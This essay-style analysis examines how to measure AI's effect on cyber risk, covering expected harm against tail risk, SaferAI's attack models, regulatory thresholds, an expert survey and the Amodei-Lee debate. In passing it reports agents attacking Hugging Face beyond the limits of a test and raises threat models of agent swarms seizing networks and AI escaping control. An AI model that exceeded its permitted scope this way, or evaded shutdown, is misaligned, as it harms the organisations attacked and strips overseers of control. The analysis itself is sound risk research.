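With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. It fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage by leading states. The estimates were significantly higher with an AI model that could reliably solve every task in both tests. Models have improved so much since 2025 that these higher estimates are probably closer to the present situation. The researchers found that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

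The AI-generated estimates may be much too low. In the scenario that both humans and the AI assessed, their probabilities were similar, but the AI's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the AI's. The AI also occasionally predicted that a model would help less if it could solve harder tasks in addition to the easier ones.

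The scenarios mostly concern everyday risk. Six are ordinary crimes, and the researchers favoured attacks that had often happened before. Two attacks on electricity suppliers come closest to a catastrophe, but one of them would cut off only tens of thousands of customers. The nine models are therefore better evidence about how AI changes common attacks than about the chance of a $100 billion event.

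### Why multiplying best guesses hides the tail

People tend to give the value they consider most likely, and for quantities with a long tail that value is well below the average. The models fit a curve to each expert's range of uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, they use one whose average is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. Suppose an expert gives these invented estimates:

| | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Average |
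|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per year | 5 | 10 | 75 | 20 |
| Damage per attack | $1 million | $2 million | $27 million | $6 million |

Multiplying the best guesses gives $20 million a year. Multiplying the averages, which is correct if the two quantities are independent, gives $120 million. Multiplying the highest values gives about $2 billion.

The researchers used Monte Carlo simulation to keep the whole range. The computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible answers. Each round uses only one expert's curves because someone who expects many attackers may also expect high damage, and mixing the experts' answers would hide that connection.

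In the human estimates for small-company ransomware, the average increase was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results, because a minority of the results were very high. A calculation using only best guesses would have missed those high results.

A narrower range can also make risk appear to fall. Suppose the expert in the example above thinks AI will raise the most likely damage from $2 million to $3 million, but narrows the range to between $1 million and $5 million. The average then falls from $6 million to $3 million. Something similar happened in the two scenarios where expected harm declined. The simulated specialists argued that AI tools could mislead and hinder capable attackers, but they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. The reported decline is therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

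Even a full simulation leaves out part of the tail, because the curves describe how unsure the experts are about *average* annual damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. The simulation therefore gives a range for expected annual harm, but not an exceedance probability (the chance that damage in a given year exceeds a certain amount). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that its approach probably underestimates total risk when damage is heavy-tailed, and recommends modelling the tail separately.

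### How small gains at every step add up

Suppose an attack has five steps and the attackers have a 50% chance of completing each. Their chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI raises their chance on every step to 80%, the overall chance becomes 0.8⁵, or about 33%, more than ten times as high. If AI raises their chance on only one step to 80%, the overall chance is just 5%. A test of a single skill can therefore show a large improvement when the threat has barely changed, and modest improvements across all five skills can greatly increase the threat.

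Errors multiply in the same way. If the true chance at each of five steps is 50% and the experts say 60%, the overall estimate is about 2.5 times too high. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by altering 3 of the 12 probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them. They warned the reviewer that some values might be false, and the reviewer objected to all three. But when the researchers raised one best estimate from 70% to 90%, the reviewer called the figures only "a little high". Such a review can catch large errors, but several small ones could still distort the result.

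Multiplying the chances of each step is correct only if each figure is the chance of completing that step given that the attackers completed the earlier ones. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all groups are skilled and complete any step 80% of the time, while the others do so 20% of the time. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives an overall chance of 3%. The actual chance is 16%, because most of the groups that reach the later steps are skilled. An expert who took this into account would give the five steps chances of 50%, 68%, 76%, 79% and 80%. For the SaferAI models, experts are asked to estimate the chance of each step given success at the previous one, though they may find that hard to imagine.

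Dependence between steps also changes how much AI raises the overall chance of success. In the extreme case, a single ability determines success at every step, so a group completes either all five or none. If AI then raises the chance of completing each step from 50% to 80%, the overall chance also rises from 50% to 80%. This is a much smaller proportional gain than the rise from 3% to 33% when the steps are independent.

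The four main factors can also depend on each other. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals may attempt them, and defenders may spend more to stop them. SaferAI models the factors as independent and assumes that defences don't improve. A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that such reactions could dominate the result, and that asking experts directly for the total damage would be better. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total might each imagine a different scenario. It hopes to use both methods and compare them.

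The commenter's objection is strongest for catastrophes, because governments and companies would probably react to serious damage in ways that no list of attack steps includes. But defenders can't tell from a single total where to intervene. In the small-company scenario, attackers without AI found it harder to gain administrator rights than to move between computers. With the AI of late 2025, moving between computers was harder. A company could use that result to decide which defence to improve first, even if the total damage estimate is wrong.

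Nuclear safety offers a precedent for using imperfect estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, its first systematic study of reactor accident probabilities, in 1975, but partly rejected the findings in 1979. SaferAI notes that the study had still identified seemingly minor events as major contributors to the risk, and that the Three Mile Island accident developed from such events.

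### What would count as a failed forecast?

Insurers can't directly check a simulation's estimate of a 1-in-200-year loss, but they can compare its estimate of a 1-in-10-year loss with actual losses. If losses reached that amount in four of the next ten years, the model would be in serious doubt, because four or more such years would occur only about 1% of the time if it were correct. After a real outage, modellers can also test their map of shared suppliers by comparing the customers it lists with those who made claims. A model could pass both tests and still be wrong about how often a destructive worm will occur.

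A survey answer such as "shocking but possible" can't be proved wrong, because it fits whether the event happens next year or never. Numerical forecasts can be tested, but rarely on a single question. If a forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated events a 15% chance and none happens, that is fairly strong evidence of overestimation, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only 4% of the time. The worm forecasts for 2026 are harder to score because they assume a particular improvement in attackers' abilities. Even if that improvement occurred and the year passed without a $10 billion worm, someone who had considered the 41% and 15% estimates equally likely to be right would be only 59% confident in the lower one.

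Murray and colleagues propose a test for their method. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and consistent yearly estimates show no effect, that would be significant evidence against it. The test works for total damage but can fail for a single type of attack. If one type causes $5 billion of the world's roughly $500 billion in annual cybercrime losses, a tenfold rise adds $45 billion, or 9%, which is far too small to detect in such uncertain totals.

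Narrower predictions are easier to check. One of the models predicts that each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks that combine encryption with data theft once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect that security firms could detect a change that large. If AI reached that level and gangs had access to it, but the number of these attacks per gang stayed flat, the prediction would be wrong. Better defences could explain the result, but then the model's assumption that defences stay the same would be wrong.

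Experiments can test individual steps sooner. Researchers could publish a prediction of how much AI will help, then compare people who attempt a hacking task with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a human uplift study of this general kind. SaferAI hadn't yet compared its models with real incident data when it wrote its post. Security firms could supply much of the data it needs to check its ransomware models, but they have records of few, if any, attempts at large-scale sabotage to compare with its infrastructure models.

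## Which measure do arguments about catastrophic AI risk need?

People who warn about AI and cyberattacks make at least four different claims, and each needs its own measure. SaferAI's models, for example, estimate expected annual harm. Even an accurate estimate of that is a poor guide to the chance of a single $100 billion attack.

| Claim | Quantity it needs |
|---|---|
| AI will make cyberattacks cost society more in total | Expected annual harm |
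| AI could cause a single disaster too large to absorb | Exceedance probability at a stated threshold |
| AI could bring about a collapse or loss of control that nobody can undo | The chance that an irreversible event ever happens |
| A developer should withhold or restrict a particular model | The change in any of these that the release would cause |

The chance of an irreversible event has to be estimated over a long period, because a small annual chance accumulates. At 0.1% a year, the chance over 50 years is almost 5%.

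A release decision depends on how much releasing the model would change the risk. Suppose the annual chance of a $100 billion attack is 2% if a developer withholds a model and 2.3% if the developer releases it. The release adds 0.3 percentage points to the annual risk. If someone else would publish an equally capable open-weight model six months later, that increase lasts only six months. A release can also reduce everyday losses while raising the risk of catastrophe, for example by helping banks stop most fraud but also helping a few saboteurs.

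### Laws and company policies

Laws and company policies mix these quantities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording used by three leading developers. The table adds the main laws and the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Rule | What it covers | Nearest quantity |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Exceedance probability at $1 billion |
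| EU Code of Practice | A risk of large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | None, because companies set their own risk tiers |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Change in expected annual harm |
| OpenAI's "High" level, April 2025 | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws | None, because it describes an ability |
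| OpenAI's "Critical" level, April 2025 | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None, because it describes an ability |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No cyber threshold | None |

SB 53 sets a minimum size for the damage but no minimum probability. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks, and a lawyer could argue that either a 3% or a 0.01% chance of a billion-dollar incident is material. The damage has to come from a single incident, so a thousand separate $2 million extortions don't count. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, which may exclude attacks in which a gang directs an AI tool through each stage. The law also covers models that evade their developer's control, but only where there is a risk of damage on the same scale,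 so it would exclude a permanent loss of control that did little damage.

Anterola and colleagues point out that California can fine developers for breaking their own published frameworks but not for exceeding a limit shared by all developers. The companies' wording therefore matters a great deal, but it is also inconsistent.

Google DeepMind's phrase combines an average ("expected harm") with what sounds like the size of one attack ("severe scale"). A model that caused millions of extra phishing losses could cross a threshold based on the average, but not one based on the size of a single attack.

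OpenAI's two levels describe what a model can do. Its framework tracks only dangers that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. But it sets the "High" level at abilities that would mostly help ordinary criminals. That may be sensible, because a developer can test for these abilities and can't test for a $100 billion attack. However, a model that reaches "High" doesn't necessarily make such an attack more likely.

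Anthropic's earlier policy acknowledged that destructive cyber abilities could pose serious risks but postponed setting a threshold for them. Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped these abilities as a category. They compare two models from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed a simulated takeover of a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but triggered no formal step in Anthropic's policy. This is fair criticism of Anthropic's written commitments, but Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, so it isn't evidence of laxer conduct.

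### A common threshold based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum standard that outsiders could check at every company, and for cyber risk they take expected harm as its basis. They start from the estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they multiply attempts, chance of success and harm per success, much as SaferAI's models do. They then estimate how many attempts a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it, and how often those would succeed. Grouping the ten kinds gives these totals:

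| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, common malware, email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Extortion of large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Unknown flaws and supply-chain attacks | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Disruption of infrastructure, national-scale attacks | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
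| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The inputs are assumptions, chosen so that the ten kinds add up to $500 billion. The researchers describe the result as an illustration, and their only firm claim is that unrestricted public access would add well over $1 billion a year.

The model holds the harm per successful attack fixed, at no more than $10 billion. In the model, AI can make attacks more numerous and more likely to succeed but not larger, so the chance of a $100 billion event is zero with or without AI. The model also leaves out common-mode failure. It adds up the kinds of attack separately, so it cannot represent one flaw causing 10,000 losses at once.

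The fixed sizes also make it possible to count the model's large incidents. Without AI, the model implies six infrastructure disruptions a year costing $3 billion each and 1.2 national-scale attacks costing $10 billion each. This total of 7.2 a year looks far too high, since Johansmeyer's catalogue has 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998. AI adds about one more every 380 years. The yearly harm AI adds is therefore 68 times the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53, but the number of incidents above $1 billion rises by less than 0.04%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that SB 53's figure applies to one incident while theirs is a yearly total, and they use it only as a rough reference. Even so, a reader who saw only that comparison could easily think the model predicts many more catastrophes.

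The calculation also counts only additional attempts, so it leaves out any benefit existing criminals get from AI. If existing phishing attempts succeeded as often as the new AI-assisted ones, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. The calculation leaves out any benefit to defenders too. If defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the added harm in the first row of the table, the total would drop to $30.7 billion.

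The choice of measure matters most when the researchers compare ways of releasing a model. They assume that restricting access to vetted customers would cut the harm from the least skilled criminals by 99.9%, but the harm from leading states by only 91%, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer. Total added harm then falls from $67.9 billion to $0.32 billion, or by more than 99%. A regulator who looked only at expected harm would consider the problem almost solved, even though about a tenth of the added risk of national-scale attacks would remain. Anterola and colleagues say the percentages are guesses, but vetting plausibly works better against petty criminals than against intelligence agencies.

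The threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on any of these dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it can complete the 32-step takeover at all, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. They require the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate to be above zero, which is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the matter. But with the method they name, a single success in any number of attempts meets this requirement. Outsiders can repeat the test, but it measures the ability to take over one undefended company, which is closer to everyday extortion than to a $100 billion attack. They propose further levels for finding flaws independently and for breaking into well-defended targets.

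### What 272 experts meant by a catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, who judged 24 kinds of risk. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which respondents see each other's answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each was in the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

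For cyberattacks and weapons, the average probability of catastrophic harm was 21% if governments and companies took no new precautions specific to AI, and 12% if they took pragmatic ones. A 21% probability over five years is about 4.6% a year if the risk is the same each year.

The 4.6% figure also covers biological, chemical and autonomous weapons, which could more easily kill a million people, so it shouldn't be used as the annual chance of a $100 billion cyberattack. The scale also doesn't make clear whether the $100 billion has to come from one event. The researchers first set the level at $10 billion, then raised it because yearly damage from some risks already exceeded that. As evidence, they cite the same study that puts cybercrime at $500 billion a year, which is above the new level too.

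At least one expert noticed the difficulty, writing that "Cyber attacks already cause more economic damage per year than the catastrophic rating." The expert gave that rating as $20 billion a year rather than the study's $100 billion, but the point holds for both figures. If yearly totals count, catastrophe is nearly certain, because AI would have to cause only 4% of $500 billion in yearly damage for the total to reach $100 billion within five years. An expert thinking of a single disaster could reasonably have answered a few per cent. The average of 21% probably combines both readings, in proportions nobody can determine.

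The definition's thresholds for deaths and financial losses are also far from equivalent. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $14 million. At that rate, a million deaths are equivalent to $14 trillion, or 140 times the financial threshold. California's two thresholds are much closer to each other, since 50 deaths are equivalent to $700 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do, as happened in the survey on worms.

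### A 20% rise in crime against one more percentage point

Suppose AI increases everyday cyber damage by a fifth, and also raises the annual chance of a $100 billion event by one percentage point. The additions to expected annual harm are:

20% × $500 billion = $100 billion

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

By this measure, the rise in everyday damage matters 100 times as much as the extra percentage point of risk. The $100 billion event would have to go from impossible to certain to add as much as that rise does. A 0.2% rise in everyday damage would match the extra percentage point, and no survey of cybercrime could detect a change that small.

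These figures compare two harms but leave out the cost of preventing them. If restricting one model cost $200 million a year and removed the extra percentage point, it would be worth doing regardless of what happened to crime. But arguing that catastrophic attacks deserve priority because they account for more harm requires another premise. The main candidates are that the attacks could cost much more than $100 billion, that the harm could grow faster than the dollar loss, or that the damage could be irreversible.

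Because $100 billion is a minimum, the average event above that threshold costs more. If losses above it follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7, capped at $100 trillion (about a year of world output), the average event costs $2.4 trillion. The extra percentage point then adds $24 billion to expected losses, which is still only a quarter of the rise in crime. With the exponent of 1.24 from the French police data, it adds $4.4 billion.

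For a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of catastrophe to match the rise in crime, the average catastrophe would have to cost $10 trillion. At the cost per person-day in GovAI's grid study, that is equivalent to the entire US population losing electricity for nearly seven months. Size alone can therefore justify giving catastrophic risk priority only if AI raises that risk by several percentage points or enables something far worse than the attacks researchers have studied in detail. Neither is absurd, but an exponent estimated from data on stolen records or fraud complaints is not evidence for either.

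**Harm can grow faster than the dollar loss.** A blackout that closes every hospital in a region at once does more harm than the same closures spread over ten years, which is a good reason to give each dollar lost in one large event more weight. But for the large event to match the rise in crime, each dollar would need a hundred times the weight, and the documented multipliers are much smaller. NotPetya's victims and their customers together lost about five times what the victims lost alone, and a proper estimate of a $100 billion event would already include customers' losses. Deaths could close the gap, but it would take about 700,000 of them, valued at $14 million each.

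The same reasoning can also give more weight to everyday victims. Suppose everyone has $200,000, and that losing a given share of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth, a common assumption in economics. An attack that costs 100 million people $1,000 each and a wave of fraud that costs a million people $100,000 each both cost $100 billion in total. The fraud does about 38% more harm, because each victim loses half their wealth rather than 0.5% of it. The spread-out loss is worse only if it also breaks something that people share, such as emergency care or the banking system.

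An irreversible loss recurs every year. An event that permanently cut world output by 1% would cost about $1 trillion a year, or $33 trillion in total after discounting future losses at 3% a year. One percentage point of annual risk therefore adds $330 billion of expected harm, more than three times the rise in crime. People also learn from disasters they can recover from. Companies learned to patch Windows after WannaCry, but an irreversible collapse would leave no chance to apply its lessons.

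This premise is strong enough to reverse the comparison, but it fits very few cyberattacks. Companies recovered from both NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage. Deaths are irreversible, but earlier attacks have caused few. Nobody can take back stolen model weights, but open-weight models usually catch up with the stolen model within months. The case that best fits the premise is an AI system that escapes control and nobody can shut down. The chance of that depends on how AI systems behave and how well developers contain them. The rate and severity of ordinary attacks are of little use in estimating it.

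An argument that rests on irreversibility doesn't need a $100 billion cyberattack, and evidence about such an attack does little to support it. But people sometimes defend a claim about permanent loss of control with figures for a costly but temporary disaster.

### Amodei's warning and Lee's objection

In September 2026 a public dispute broke out over how much attention worst cases deserve. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. Franzen (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first of the essay's three steps without waiting for other companies. The warning that drew the most criticism, quoted in Sabin (2026), was that a swarm of AI agents might seize "the entire internet" within six to 12 months by building a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's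 control). Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei's example was the attack that OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face while they were being tested. Brenner (2026), in *AI Security Risks*, puts the number of agents at roughly 700. The incident is evidence that agents can coordinate an attack outside the limits of a test. It is much weaker evidence of what agents could do to the whole internet, because these agents attacked one company and OpenAI had switched off the models' safety classifiers for the test.

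Ciaran Martin called the scenario "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning". He thinks it assumes that thirty years of defences all fail, including monitoring, network separation and the coordinated operations that dismantle botnets. Nobody has explained how one swarm would keep control of so many different systems. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) similarly cites experts who think established security and policy measures can largely control the risks.

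This criticism is convincing about the entire internet but less so about the damage, because an attacker could do enormous harm with a small part of the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Halstead and Righetti's rough upper limit for the damage from a worm today is $150 billion, not far below Amodei's hundreds of billions, and it excludes worms that adapt.

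The best-known objection about emphasis comes from Rob T. Lee, who was then chief AI officer at the SANS Institute. Dragos, whose chief executive is the similarly named Robert M. Lee, hired him in November (Dragos 2026). *Secure What Is Already Here* (Lee 2026) argues that the job of cybersecurity is "to secure what is already here", not to predict whether humanity will exist in five years. Lee accepts that the risk isn't zero and thinks the doom scenarios deserve a proper investigation, but he complains that people who investigate real attacks have done too little of that work. His position is milder than some summaries of it, which have him claiming that worst cases distract from present harm.

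Lee begins with cost. The Mirai botnet of 2016 consisted of hijacked cameras and video recorders, which cost the attacker nothing to run. It still cut people off from Netflix, Reddit and Twitter for much of a day. AI agents, by contrast, need computing power all the time. An attacker who rents a commercial model leaves records, and the provider can cut off access. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model has to pay for the hardware. Nobody has published what the Hugging Face attack cost to run, but Lee notes that two research groups spent about $400,000 on AI services in six days to reconstruct it.

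Cost limits a swarm that tries to occupy everything, and it should restrain criminals more than states. That limit may not last, because Guan and colleagues' worm avoids the cost by running its model on captured computers, although most cameras and routers couldn't run such a model. A typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a million dollars would buy almost 6,000 attempts at that price. That is far too few to seize the internet but might be plenty to attack a few well-chosen software suppliers.

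*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) makes a historical case against warnings of catastrophic cyberattacks. Experts have predicted a cyber catastrophe for thirty years, and Lawson says journalists treat serious people's worry as evidence that the threat is serious. The failed predictions are a good reason to discount forecasters' confidence, but like a run of quiet years, they don't show that AI has left the risk unchanged.

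Amodei and Lee are partly talking about different quantities. Amodei's claim concerns the exceedance probability at hundreds of billions of dollars, while Lee's concerns harm that is already occurring or close at hand. As Sabin quotes it, Amodei's warning includes a size and a date but no probability. If the attack would cost $300 billion, a 1% annual chance of it adds $3 billion to expected annual harm, and it would take a 33% chance to match a 20% rise in everyday damage. Judged by expected annual harm, Lee's priorities are right unless the attack is quite likely. If Amodei's real concern is that people could permanently lose control of AI systems, the dollar figure doesn't measure it, and the botnet is a poor example because defenders have dismantled botnets before. The warning is also hard to test, even with a date, because it is about what a swarm could do and would not be disproved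 if none had tried by September 2027.

In practice the two sides want many of the same things. In August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter about a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Faster patching and better-separated networks would help against both extortionists and swarms. Slowing AI development is different because it would also delay help for defenders, and any calculation of expected annual harm would count the lost everyday benefits of that help against a slowdown.

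Work on the two kinds of risk also draws on the same skilled people and takes up the same politicians' time. An investigator who spends the summer reconstructing what a swarm did to Hugging Face can't also help a hospital recover from ransomware. Lee objected that none of the three AI risk researchers who briefed US senators on 16 September had spent a career in cybersecurity or in responding to attacks.
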